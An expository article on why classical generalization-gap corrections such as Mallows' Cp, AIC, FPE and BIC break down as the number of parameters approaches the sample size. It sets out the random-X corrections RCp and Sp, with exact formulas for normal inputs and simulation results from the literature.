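# When classical generalization-gap corrections fail as the number of parameters approaches the sample size

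## Training error, test error and the classical corrections between them

A fitted model usually predicts its own training data better than it predicts new data. The generalization gap is the expected error on new data minus the error on the training data. Statisticians call its expectation the optimism of the training error. Since the 1970s they have estimated it with short formulas that need little more than the training error, the number of fitted parameters p and the number of observations n. The best known are Mallows' Cp, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC). These classical corrections add a term to the training error or multiply it by a factor. Their derivations assume either that n is much larger than p or that the predictions concern the same inputs as the training data. These assumptions cause little trouble in a regression with five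 coefficients and 200 observations, but both become doubtful when the ratio γ = p/n is 0.5, 1 or 10.

### Why the training error is too low

Suppose a response is a linear function of five inputs plus noise of variance σ² = 1, and an analyst estimates the five coefficients by least squares from 20 observations. The true coefficients would give an average squared error of about 1 on these data and on any others, because only the noise would remain. Least squares instead minimizes the squared error on the 20 observed responses, noise included. For a correct linear model with n observations and p coefficients, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the expected sum of squared residuals as (n − p)σ². Dividing by n gives an expected training error of σ²(1 − p/n), which is 0.75 in this example.

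The estimated coefficients differ a little from the true ones, which increases the expected error on fresh responses. At the same 20 inputs with new noise, that error is σ²(1 + p/n), or 1.25. Half of the 0.5 gap between training and test error arises because fitting lowers the training error 0.25 below that of the true coefficients. The other half arises because estimation error raises the test error 0.25 above it. With 200 observations, each half shrinks to 0.025.

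Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, fitted a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. The model had two parameters, and its only input was the distance of the kick. It mispredicted 31 of the 100 kicks, and Efron's formula gave an estimated downward bias of only 0.012 for that error rate. Refitted to a random subset of 20 kicks, the model mispredicted 8, and the estimated bias was 0.066. The number of parameters per observation had risen fivefold, and the correction had grown by roughly the same factor.

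Such formulas estimate the average gap over many possible samples, which may be far from the gap in a particular sample. Efron simulated 100 samples of 20 observations each and fitted three parameters to each sample. The true error rate averaged 0.342 and the training error rate 0.254. The estimated correction was close to the average difference of 0.088, but its correlation with the actual gap across samples was −0.84, so it tended to be small when the gap was large.

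### The two halves and AIC's penalty

The same split works for any model that an analyst fits by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Error here means deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood. Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of the training data at parameters θ, and L(θ) for the expected log-likelihood of a new data set of the same size. Let θ̂ be the fitted parameters, which maximize ℓ, and θ₀ the best possible ones, which maximize L. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, sets out the standard decomposition:

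ℓ(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)] + [ℓ(θ₀) − L(θ₀)] + [L(θ₀) − L(θ̂)]

The middle bracket averages zero, since θ₀ does not depend on the training sample. The bracket before it is the advantage that fitting gains on the training data, and the bracket after it is the price of estimation error on new data. Each of these two compares a function at its peak with the same function a short distance away. The slope at a peak is zero, so the leading term of the expansion is quadratic in both cases:

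ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀) ≈ L(θ₀) − L(θ̂) ≈ ½ n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ₀)

Here J is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood per observation. With p fixed and n growing, the curvature of the training log-likelihood settles down to the same J, which is why the halves agree. If the model is also correct, θ̂ − θ₀ is approximately normal with covariance J⁻¹/n, and n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ₀) behaves like the sum of p squared standard normal variables, whose mean is p. Each half is then p/2 and the whole gap is p. The lecture notes *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) reach the same total from two biases of p/2. Doubling it to get to the deviance scale gives

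AIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2p.

For least squares with normal noise of known variance, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, so the expansion omits no terms. A penalty of 2p on the deviance scale becomes 2σ²p/n on the scale of average squared error, which is 0.5 in the example above. Adding it to the training error gives Mallows' Cp. Rosset and Tibshirani point out that this correction is exact for new responses at the training inputs, and it requires only that the inputs be linearly independent, not that n be large compared with p.

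For most other models the penalty is an approximation, and Kitagawa measured how good it is for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. AIC's correction on the log-likelihood scale is 2, the number of parameters. When the data were normal, the simulated gap was 2.272 with 25 observations, 2.061 with 100 and 2.006 with 1,600. When the data came from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the gap was 3.874 with 25 observations and 3.502 with 1,600. More data does not remove AIC's error in this case, because its derivation assumes that the model is correct. TIC replaces the number of parameters with a quantity that allows for a wrong model, and its theoretical value here is 3.5. But the analyst has to estimate that quantity, and with 25 observations the estimates averaged only 2.594.

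### Errors at old inputs and at new ones

"New data" can mean two things. Fixed-X error is the expected error for new responses at the inputs already in the training set. Random-X error is the expected error at new inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. With f̂ for the fitted prediction function, yᵢ* for a fresh response at the training input xᵢ, and (x₀, y₀) for an entirely new pair, the definitions under squared error are:

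fixed-X error = (1/n) Σ E[(yᵢ* − f̂(xᵢ))²], with the inputs held fixed

random-X error = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²]

Rosset and Tibshirani also define a "same-X" error, which averages the fixed-X error over random draws of the training inputs. They find that it is basically identical to fixed-X error for estimating prediction error.

Rosset and Tibshirani argue for random-X error because most applications of prediction involve new inputs. Fixed-X error is appropriate for some problems. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) mentions the case in which the inputs are fixed and only the measurements are noisy, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment at the same doses. The choice often matters little in low dimensions. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, expect the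 two errors to be close when the functions are smooth and n is large relative to p, and to differ otherwise.

Fixed-X error, measured on new responses at the training inputs, can behave differently from error at new inputs in quite small problems too. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, simulated 100 training points with five inputs and predicted each response by averaging over the k nearest training points. At a training input, the nearest point is the input itself, so k = 1 has no bias, and averaging over more neighbours increases bias but lowers variance. At a new input, the nearest training point may be some distance away. In that case k = 1 did not have the lowest bias, and raising k from 1 towards 10 lowered both bias and variance. At least in this example, the textbook trade-off between bias and variance held over that range of k only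 for fixed-X error.

### Degrees of freedom and Efron's identity

The fixed-X gap has a simple exact form. Compare the squared error on a training response yᵢ with the squared error on a fresh response yᵢ* at the same input. The two responses have the same mean and variance, and the prediction f̂(xᵢ) is the same in both. Only the cross-term differs, because yᵢ helped to determine the prediction and yᵢ* did not. Expanding the squares leaves an expected difference of 2 Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)), and averaging over the observations gives Efron's identity:

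fixed-X optimism = 2σ² df/n, where df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ))

The degrees of freedom of the fit, df, measure how strongly the fitted values follow the training responses. The identity requires independent noise of constant variance, but it holds for any fitting method and any n.

For least squares with p linearly independent inputs, df equals p. For methods that search among inputs, the parameter count can understate df. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) gives an example with 20 observations and 10 candidate inputs. Best-subset selection, which penalizes the number of inputs it keeps and fits those by ordinary least squares, had about 9 degrees of freedom when its models averaged slightly fewer than 3 nonzero coefficients. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, also uses the data to choose inputs, but its degrees of freedom equal the expected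 number it keeps, because shrinking the coefficients exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search.

### Leave-one-out and generalized cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates test error without a formula for the gap, by measuring error on observations left out of the fit. In the leave-one-out form, the analyst fits the model n times, omitting a different observation each time, and averages the errors on the omitted observations.

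Least squares makes the n refits unnecessary. Let hᵢᵢ be the amount by which the fitted value at xᵢ moves when yᵢ moves by one unit; it is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X holds the training inputs. The error on observation i after omitting it is exactly

(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

An observation with hᵢᵢ = 0.25 has its residual inflated by a third, and one that nearly determines its own fitted value has it inflated enormously. The hᵢᵢ add up to p, so their average is p/n. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) puts this average in place of each separate hᵢᵢ, or more generally df/n:

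GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)²

In the example with 20 observations and five coefficients, dividing the expected training error of 0.75 by 0.75² gives 1.33. This exceeds the fixed-X error of 1.25 and is close to the random-X error, which is 1.36 if the inputs are normally distributed.

This is expected, because leave-one-out predicts at an input missing from the data it fitted. Efron stressed that cross-validation and Cp estimate different things, and compared them on 20 simulated samples of 20 points. For fixed-X error, Cp had a mean squared error of 0.35 and cross-validation 1.60. For random-X error, Cp had 1.71 and cross-validation 1.47, so cross-validation was slightly more accurate. Twenty samples are weak evidence, and Efron was cautious in preferring Cp for its efficiency.

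Whether a correction estimated error at the training inputs or at new ones seemed to matter little when models had few parameters. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that for maximum-likelihood models, leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC become equivalent ways to choose a model as n grows. When p stays fixed, the gap between training and test error has the same leading term at the training inputs as at new ones.

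### What the named criteria estimate

Each criterion adds a penalty to a measure of fit, but the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) estimates a different quantity from the others. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) leaves it out of its comparison because BIC is meant to approximate the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the model's possible parameters. A complicated model can predict well and still have a poor BIC. TIC estimates the same quantity as AIC but, according to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), relaxes the assumption that the model family contains the true distribution.

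| Criterion | Formula | Built to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2p | Expected deviance on new data, for a correct model |
| BIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + p log n | −2 times the log probability of the data under the model |
| Cp | training error + 2σ²p/n | Fixed-X squared error of least squares |
| TIC | −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2 tr(IJ⁻¹), where I is the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient for one observation | Expected deviance on new data, even for a wrong model |

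### When parameters grow with the data

The arguments behind AIC and Stone's equivalence hold p fixed while n goes to infinity, so γ = p/n and the gap per observation both go to zero. In proportional asymptotics, p and n grow together with γ fixed, and the gap per observation does not vanish. With 100 observations and 50 coefficients, the limit with γ = 0.5 is usually a more accurate approximation than the limit with p fixed.

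Interpolation means fitting every training response exactly, including its noise, so that the training error is zero. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which this first becomes possible. For least squares with linearly independent inputs, the threshold is p = n. Beyond it, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest Euclidean length. A model with more parameters than observations does not necessarily interpolate. The survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) leaves out large-scale pretraining of language models because these models are often trained on the same data only once or a few times and need not reach near-zero training loss.

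In double descent, the test error falls at first as a model grows, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, then falls again. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with minimum-norm least squares, using 100 observations and between 1 and 300 inputs. In their example, the model that predicts best lies beyond the threshold. Luo and Zhu (2025) explain in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* that the generalization gap is widest around the peak because the training error has reached zero while the test error is high.

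### Three ways for a correction to fail

A classical correction can break down in this regime for three different reasons, and each needs a different repair.

One source of error is that the expansion behind the formula stops too early. AIC keeps the quadratic term and treats the curvature as fixed. The omitted terms are negligible when p/n is 0.01 but may not be when p/n is 0.5. Even in Kitagawa's two-parameter normal model, the exact gap is 2n/(n − 3), while AIC uses 2, which is 12 percent too small at 25 observations. An exact calculation, where one exists, removes this error. Otherwise, the remedy is to derive the correction from the proportional limit instead of the fixed-p limit.

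Adding terms to a correction formula does not help if the formula estimates the wrong error. Cp is exact for least squares at every p up to n, but only for fixed-X error, which can be far from random-X error, the error of interest, when a model interpolates. An interpolating model's fitted values are the training responses themselves, so its degrees of freedom equal n and its fixed-X error is 2σ², half from the noise it has copied and half from the noise in the fresh responses. As Curth notes, this holds for every interpolating model, however many parameters it has, so double descent cannot appear in fixed-X error. Random-X error can differ greatly between such models. Patil and colleagues give the extreme case of an interpolating model whose random-X error falls towards σ², the lowest value possible, as n grows, while its fixed-X error stays at 2σ². Efron's identity still holds for interpolating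 models, but it cannot help choose among them because they all have the same fixed-X error.

The remaining failure is that training error no longer distinguishes between models. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) observes that once many models reach zero training error, they have to be compared by their population error. An additive correction then ranks them by the penalty alone. For least squares at the threshold, where p = n, a multiplicative correction such as GCV becomes zero divided by zero and is undefined. The same happens to the leave-one-out shortcut and to the usual estimate of σ², which is the sum of squared residuals over n − p. Refitting without one observation still produces a meaningful error on the omitted point, so the data still contain information about test error even though the residuals of the full fit do not. Any replacement must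 therefore use more than those residuals.

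## Mallows' Cp when predictions are made at new inputs

Mallows designed Cp in 1973 to estimate a scaled sum of squared errors at the inputs in the data. Predictions at new inputs need a larger correction than Cp's 2σ²p/n. If the inputs are normally distributed and the linear model is correct, an exact formula gives the difference.

### The exact gap for normal inputs

Suppose each input x is a vector of p numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The response is y = xᵀβ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² and is independent of x. Least squares produces the estimate β̂ from n observations, with p < n − 1. The expected training error is still σ²(1 − p/n), so we only need to find the error at a new input.

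At a new input x₀ the prediction misses the response by ε₀ − x₀ᵀ(β̂ − β). The fresh noise ε₀ is independent of the training data, and x₀ has covariance Σ, so

random-X error = σ² + E[(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β)].

Take the average over the training noise first. For given training inputs X, the estimation error β̂ − β has mean zero and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which turns the last term into σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹), where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. Then take the average over X. For normal inputs the matrix XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the chi-squared, and the mean of its inverse is

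E[(XᵀX)⁻¹] = Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1).

Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel and leave the p × p identity matrix, whose trace is p. The estimation error therefore adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the error at new inputs. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the same argument in three lines. Subtracting the expected training error leaves

random-X gap = σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)).

The denominator n − p − 1 comes from the mean of a reciprocal chi-squared variable. We can rescale the inputs so that Σ is the identity without changing any prediction. The j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is then the reciprocal of the residual sum of squares from regressing input j on the other p − 1 inputs. This residual sum of squares is a chi-squared variable with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2), which here is 1/(n − p − 1). When p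 is close to n, the other inputs can reproduce nearly all of input j within the training sample, so the data contain very little information about its coefficient.

The mismatch between XᵀX/n and Σ doesn't affect Cp, which estimates error at the training inputs. There, XᵀX/n replaces Σ in the trace and cancels with its inverse, giving exactly σ²p/n whatever the inputs are. At new inputs, the mismatch remains. It disappears as n grows if p stays fixed, but not if p grows in proportion to n.

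### How much Cp leaves out

For n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| p | Expected training error | Cp's correction | Gap at new inputs | Expected error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

With 10 inputs, the omission has little effect. With 50, Cp underestimates the gap by about a third. With 90, it underestimates the gap by more than four fifths, and its average error estimate is 1.9, while the model's expected error is 11.

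The gap has two parts, which are equal in the classical argument but differ when predictions are made at new inputs. Fitting lowers the expected training error by σ²p/n, which cannot exceed σ² because training error cannot be negative. Estimation error contributes σ²p/(n − p − 1), which has no upper bound. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, this contribution is 10 at p = 90 and 98 at p = 98, and its mean is infinite at p = 99. In proportional asymptotics the gap tends to σ²(γ + γ/(1 − γ)), and Cp underestimates it by σ²γ²/(1 − γ). This shortfall is of order γ² when γ is small, so Cp can work well at new inputs when there are few parameters relative to the sample size.

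Patil and colleagues use the random-X gap of least squares as a yardstick for the complexity of other prediction models, including ones that interpolate.

These figures are averages over training samples, and the error can vary a good deal from one sample to another. Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, gives its full distribution for normal data. The error of a particular fitted model is σ² times one plus the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, with p and n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, its standard deviation is 0.05 at p = 10, 0.30 at p = 50 and 5.6 at p = 90. Close to the threshold, even a perfect estimate of the average error would therefore be a poor guide to the error of the model the analyst has fitted.

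Leeb's setting also does not require the model to be correct. If the response and all the potential inputs are jointly normal, the same formulas hold for a regression on any subset of the inputs. The omitted inputs act as additional noise, and σ² becomes the variance of the response given the included inputs.

### Excess bias and excess variance

Outside the jointly normal case, a linear model that is wrong brings another problem. Rosset and Tibshirani separate it from the one above by writing

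random-X error = σ² + B + V + B⁺ + V⁺.

B is the average squared bias at the training inputs and V the average variance there, which for least squares is σ²p/n. The excess bias B⁺ and the excess variance V⁺ are the amounts by which bias and variance increase when the predictions move to new inputs. For normal inputs,

V⁺ = (σ²p/n) · (p + 1)/(n − p − 1),

and this is exactly what Cp omits when the linear model is correct. The formula does not involve Σ, and it holds whether or not the true function is linear. Nonlinearity enters only through the two bias terms, both of which are zero for a correct model.

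For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither excess can be negative, assuming only that the noise is independent of the inputs and that the inputs are linearly independent in the sample. The variance proof uses the fact that an average of inverses is at least as large as the inverse of the average. For example, the reciprocals of 1 and 3 average 2/3, while the reciprocal of their average is 1/2. The bias proof compares linear functions fitted to the true, noiseless values on two independent sets of n inputs. On the second set, the function fitted to the first set has at least as large a squared error as the function fitted to the second. The latter has an average squared error of B, because both sets come from the same distribution.

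V⁺ can be zero or negative for methods other than least squares. A k-nearest-neighbour prediction always averages k responses, so its variance is σ²/k at both training and new inputs, and V⁺ is zero. In ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, V⁺ becomes negative when the penalty is large enough. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated this with 100 input variables, 300 observations and no signal. For penalties above about 250, the variance was smaller at new inputs than at training inputs, and the ratio of the first to the second levelled off near 0.75.

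Zou, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses*, apply the split to models in which the inputs explain the covariance of several responses rather than a mean. They find that new inputs can again increase both bias and variance.

Bias at the training inputs shows up in the residuals, so Cp does not have to correct for it. The excess bias B⁺ is not directly reflected in the training error. A formula in p, n and σ² can give V⁺ but not B⁺, because B⁺ also depends on the unknown true function.

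### RCp, Sp and the price of not knowing the noise

Rosset and Tibshirani's first replacement, RCp, simply adds the missing variance to Cp:

RCp = training error + (σ²p/n) · (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)).

It is an unbiased estimate of random-X error if the inputs are normal, the linear model is correct and σ² is known. In practice σ² is usually unknown. The standard estimate is σ̂² = RSS/(n − p), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and substituting it into RCp gives

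Sp = RSS(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)) = σ̂² · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

Tukey proposed this criterion in 1967, several years before Mallows published Cp. In its second form, Sp is the exact random-X error, σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), with an estimate in place of σ².

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) can be written in the same form, as σ̂² · n/(n − p). Its ratio to Sp is 1 − p/((n − p)(n − 1)), so with 100 observations GCV is about 1 percent lower at p = 50 and 9 percent lower at p = 90. The ratio tends to one as n and p grow in proportion. GCV therefore contains the random-X correction for least squares, although Craven and Wahba derived it differently in the 1970s, for smoothing noisy curves.

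Estimating the noise variance makes the criterion more variable. RCp adds a fixed number to the training error, so it has the same variance as the training error. Sp multiplies the training error by roughly 1/(1 − γ)², which multiplies the variance by roughly 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Rosset and Tibshirani note that this is a 16-fold increase at γ = 0.5. With normal noise, n = 100, p = 50 and σ² = 1, both criteria have a mean of 2.02, but the standard deviation is 0.10 for RCp and 0.40 for Sp. At p = 90, both have a mean of 11, and the standard deviations are 0.04 and 4.9.

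RCp may be less precise at p = 90 than it appears. On average, the training error contributes 0.1 to the estimate and the formula's correction contributes the other 10.9. If the analyst's value for σ² is 10 percent too high, the estimate rises by 1.09, many times its nominal standard deviation. RCp is useful in this range only if σ² comes from a reliable outside source, such as repeated measurements.

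When choosing among smaller models, analysts often estimate σ² from a regression on every available input, but this estimate can be poor. Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2020), in *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs*, tested it with 40 or 1,000 observations and one fewer input than observations, which leaves the full regression a single degree of freedom for estimating the noise. When used to choose among models of increasing size, RCp with this estimate drastically overfitted in every scenario of their main simulations. Sp, which estimates the noise from each candidate model instead, overfitted strongly only some of the time and only with 40 observations.

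Even with the poor noise estimate, RCp chose much better models than Cp. More surprisingly, the random-X criteria also tended to do better when Tian and colleagues held the inputs fixed, the setting Cp was designed for. They connect this with the fixed-X criteria's tendency to choose models that are too large. A criterion that estimates each model's error without bias can still choose a poor model, because the model with the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be one whose error was underestimated.

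### Estimating the excess bias

Sp was not designed for wrong models, yet it does make some allowance for bias. When the linear model is wrong, the squared bias B enters the residuals, and Sp inflates it along with everything else. In proportional asymptotics the expected value of Sp is approximately

σ²/(1 − γ) + B/(1 − γ)².

The first term is correct for well-behaved inputs. The second amounts to a guess that the bias at new inputs is 1/(1 − γ)² times the bias at the old ones, or four times as large when γ = 0.5. Rosset and Tibshirani see no reason for this to hold in general, but they partly explain why it is often approximately true. Leave-one-out cross-validation inflates the squared residual of observation i by 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ)², where hᵢᵢ is the observation's leverage. Sp and GCV apply an averaged version of that factor, so they should do well if the leverages are similar and may fail otherwise.

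The third criterion, RCp⁺, estimates B⁺ observation by observation. The squared residual at xᵢ has expectation (1 − hᵢᵢ)σ² plus the squared bias at that point. Subtracting (1 − hᵢᵢ)σ² leaves an unbiased estimate of the squared bias, and leave-one-out provides the factor for carrying it to a new input:

estimate of B⁺ = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² − (1 − hᵢᵢ)σ²] · [1/(1 − hᵢᵢ)² − 1]

RCp⁺ is RCp plus this estimate. It again requires a known σ² and inputs for which the formula for V⁺ holds, whereas leave-one-out requires neither.

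RCp⁺ has only a limited advantage over leave-one-out. It amounts to the leave-one-out error with its variance part replaced by the theoretical value. For a given set of training inputs, the two criteria differ by a constant, so they are equally sensitive to noise in the responses. RCp⁺ can improve on leave-one-out only by removing some of the variation that comes from the draw of the inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani show that it does so when the linear model is correct and argue that it probably does in most other cases, but they have no general proof.

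### The criteria in simulation

Rosset and Tibshirani compared the criteria on samples of 100 observations, with either 50 or 10 inputs. The inputs followed a normal distribution, a uniform distribution or t(4), the heavy-tailed t distribution with four degrees of freedom. They always came in five groups, with strong correlation within each group. The true function was either linear, the sum of the inputs, or nonlinear, a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. The noise had a standard deviation of 20. Rosset and Tibshirani repeated each setting 5,000 times and scored each criterion by its mean squared error as an estimate of random-X error, relative to leave-one-out cross-validation.

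With 50 inputs and a linear truth, RCp was by far the most accurate criterion. It had no visible bias for normal and uniform inputs. For t(4) inputs it was clearly biased, because the actual excess variance was well above the theoretical value, but its mean squared error was still three to five times lower than that of any other criterion. Part of this advantage arises because RCp uses the known σ², while Sp and leave-one-out do not.

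The result reversed when the truth was nonlinear. The excess bias, which RCp does not account for, was larger than the bias at the training inputs, and RCp's mean squared error rose to as much as ten times that of leave-one-out. The same thing happened with 10 inputs when the nonlinearity was extreme. Thus, even a p/n ratio as low as 0.1 does not prevent excess bias, although it makes the excess variance almost negligible.

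RCp⁺ still worked when the truth was nonlinear, but it was hardly better than leave-one-out. With 50 normal or uniform inputs, its mean squared error was between 0.1 and 0.7 percent lower. Sp did slightly better still, with no evident bias in those settings even when the truth was nonlinear. With t(4) inputs and a nonlinear truth, Sp was biased, but its lower variance more than offset the bias. Sp failed in one of the settings with 10 inputs, where the inputs were normal and the truth was strongly nonlinear. It was substantially biased there, while RCp⁺ and leave-one-out were not. Rosset and Tibshirani attribute the failure to leverages that vary too much for an average factor to work.

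These results favour Sp or leave-one-out over the more elaborate RCp⁺ when the analyst does not know σ² and does not trust the linear model. But they cover only six combinations of inputs and truth at each size, and none with p/n above 0.5, where the formulas differ most.

### Inputs that are not normal

The excess variance was close to its theoretical value for uniform inputs and well above it for t(4) inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani have an asymptotic result that covers many non-normal inputs. Suppose each input vector is x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the components of z are independent draws from a single distribution with mean zero and variance one. If p/n tends to γ < 1, then

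V⁺ → σ²γ²/(1 − γ),

whatever that distribution is. The proof uses the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, a result about large random matrices. If Z is the matrix whose rows are the training z's, the total variance at new inputs is σ²p/n times the average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of ZᵀZ/n. The theorem says that the distribution of these eigenvalues settles to a fixed shape that depends only on γ. The average of 1/λ must then have the same limit as in the normal case, which is 1/(1 − γ).

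The condition on x is restrictive because it requires inputs to be linear mixtures of independent components, and mixing averages out extreme values. Rosset and Tibshirani explain that such inputs can have heavy tails or complicated dependence, but not both. Their t(4) inputs had both, and the formula failed for them. The formula held for the uniform inputs, although they did not meet the condition either.

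Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows in which direction the formula fails. If the linear model is correct, estimation adds an expected error of σ² E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)] at a new input, where ℓ is the leverage of that input once it is added to the n training inputs. The mean of ℓ is p/(n + 1) whatever the input distribution. Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) curves upwards, its average for a given mean of ℓ is lowest when all leverages are equal, so the added error is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1). Normal inputs give σ²p/(n − p − 1), which is very close to this minimum, because in high dimensions the rescaled input vectors all have nearly the same length and none has unusual leverage. Heavy tails that affect many coordinates of the input vector at once give a few observations very high leverage, so the fit depends on fewer points.

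Cp is therefore too low even when the inputs are not normal. With 100 observations, 90 inputs and σ² = 1, estimation adds at least 8.2 to the expected error under any distribution of inputs, while Cp accounts for only 0.9 of this. Non-normal inputs can also make RCp and Sp too low, and the bound does not limit by how much. Mourtada notes that results based on the Marchenko–Pastur theorem describe typical large samples, and that the expected error can still be infinite if rare samples have nearly linearly dependent inputs.

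Rosset and Tibshirani suggest a way to avoid the assumption but do not test it. If many inputs without responses are available, as with images that are expensive to label, an analyst can use them to estimate Σ and then compute σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹) for the actual training inputs. This replaces the theoretical variance with one estimated from data, but it still requires a value for σ² and does not correct for the excess bias.

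## AIC, AICc, FPE and BIC when a good model needs many parameters

Analysts use AIC and its relatives mainly to choose among models. The criterion's values can be wrong and still lead to a good choice, as long as they are wrong by the same factor for every model. When p is a sizeable fraction of n, that factor depends heavily on p. Leeb derived this factor for problems in which even a good model needs many parameters. One motivating example is a study that predicted breast cancer recurrence from 70 genes, selected from about 25,000 using a sample of 78.

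Leeb assumes that the inputs and the response are jointly normal, so no candidate model has to be correct. The response may depend on infinitely many inputs. Each candidate contains p of them, with coefficients fitted by least squares. There may be far more candidates than observations. Leeb judges a fitted model by its random-X error given the training sample.

### How each criterion distorts the error

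AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples. The final prediction error (FPE), which Akaike proposed before AIC, amounts to Cp with a separate noise estimate for each candidate model.

When the noise variance is unknown, AIC for least squares is n log(RSS/n) + 2p, plus terms that are the same for every model. Dividing by n and exponentiating keeps the models in the same order and turns AIC into the training error times e^(2p/n). The same step turns BIC into the training error times n^(p/n), and AICc into the training error times e^(2(p+1)/(n−p−2)). FPE is already the training error times (n + p)/(n − p).

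Let σₘ² be the variance of the response given the inputs in model m. RSS then behaves like σₘ² times a chi-squared variable with n − p degrees of freedom, so in proportional asymptotics the training error tends to σₘ²(1 − γ). The random-X error tends to σₘ²/(1 − γ). The training error is therefore (1 − γ)² times the random-X error, and GCV divides by exactly this amount. The other criteria apply a different multiplier, which leaves them off by the factors in this table:

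| Criterion | Multiplier of the training error | Criterion ÷ random-X error | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCV | 1/(1 − γ)² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIC | e^(2γ) | e^(2γ)(1 − γ)² | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| FPE | (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) | 1 − γ² | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| AICc | e^(2γ/(1−γ)) | e^(2γ/(1−γ))(1 − γ)² | 1.01 | 1.85 | 657,000 |
| BIC, n = 100 | n^γ | n^γ(1 − γ)² | 1.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

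For small γ, the factors for AIC and FPE are about 1 − γ² and the factor for AICc is about 1 + γ², so all three are almost interchangeable with GCV when models are small. At γ = 0.9, AIC gives 6 percent of the random-X error. The AICc entry is a large-sample limit, and the exact multiplier is larger in small samples. With 100 observations and 90 parameters, the exact multiplier makes AICc about 76 million times the random-X error.

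BIC's factor has no finite limit because n^γ keeps growing with n. Leeb states that the factor exceeds one for every model with more than one parameter, but the last entry in the table is an exception. With 100 observations, the factor drops below one at 87 parameters. With 1,000 observations, it is 5.0 at γ = 0.9 and drops below one at about γ = 0.965. At p = n − 2, it is roughly 4/n. BIC therefore overestimates the error of moderately large models and underestimates it when p is close to n.

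### Why the wrong model wins

Suppose an analyst compares three nested models with 10, 50 and 90 inputs on 100 observations, and their random-X errors are 4, 3 and 10, so the model with 50 inputs is best. Multiplying the errors by the factors in the table gives AIC values of 3.96, 2.04 and 0.60, so AIC selects the model with 90 inputs, whose error is more than three times the lowest. FPE selects the same model. The AICc values are 4.05, 5.54 and 6.6 million, and the BIC values are 5.1, 7.5 and 6.3, so both criteria select the model with 10 inputs.

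The distortion is easiest to see when the added inputs are useless, so that σₘ² stays constant as p grows. The random-X error then rises in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). AIC changes in proportion to (1 − γ)e^(2γ), which rises only until γ = 0.5 and then falls. Beyond about γ = 0.8 it is lower than for a model with no inputs. BIC starts to fall at γ = 1 − 1/log n, which is 0.78 for 100 observations. FPE keeps rising, but only in proportion to 1 + γ, which is the right rate for fixed-X error. AICc rises faster than the random-X error throughout.

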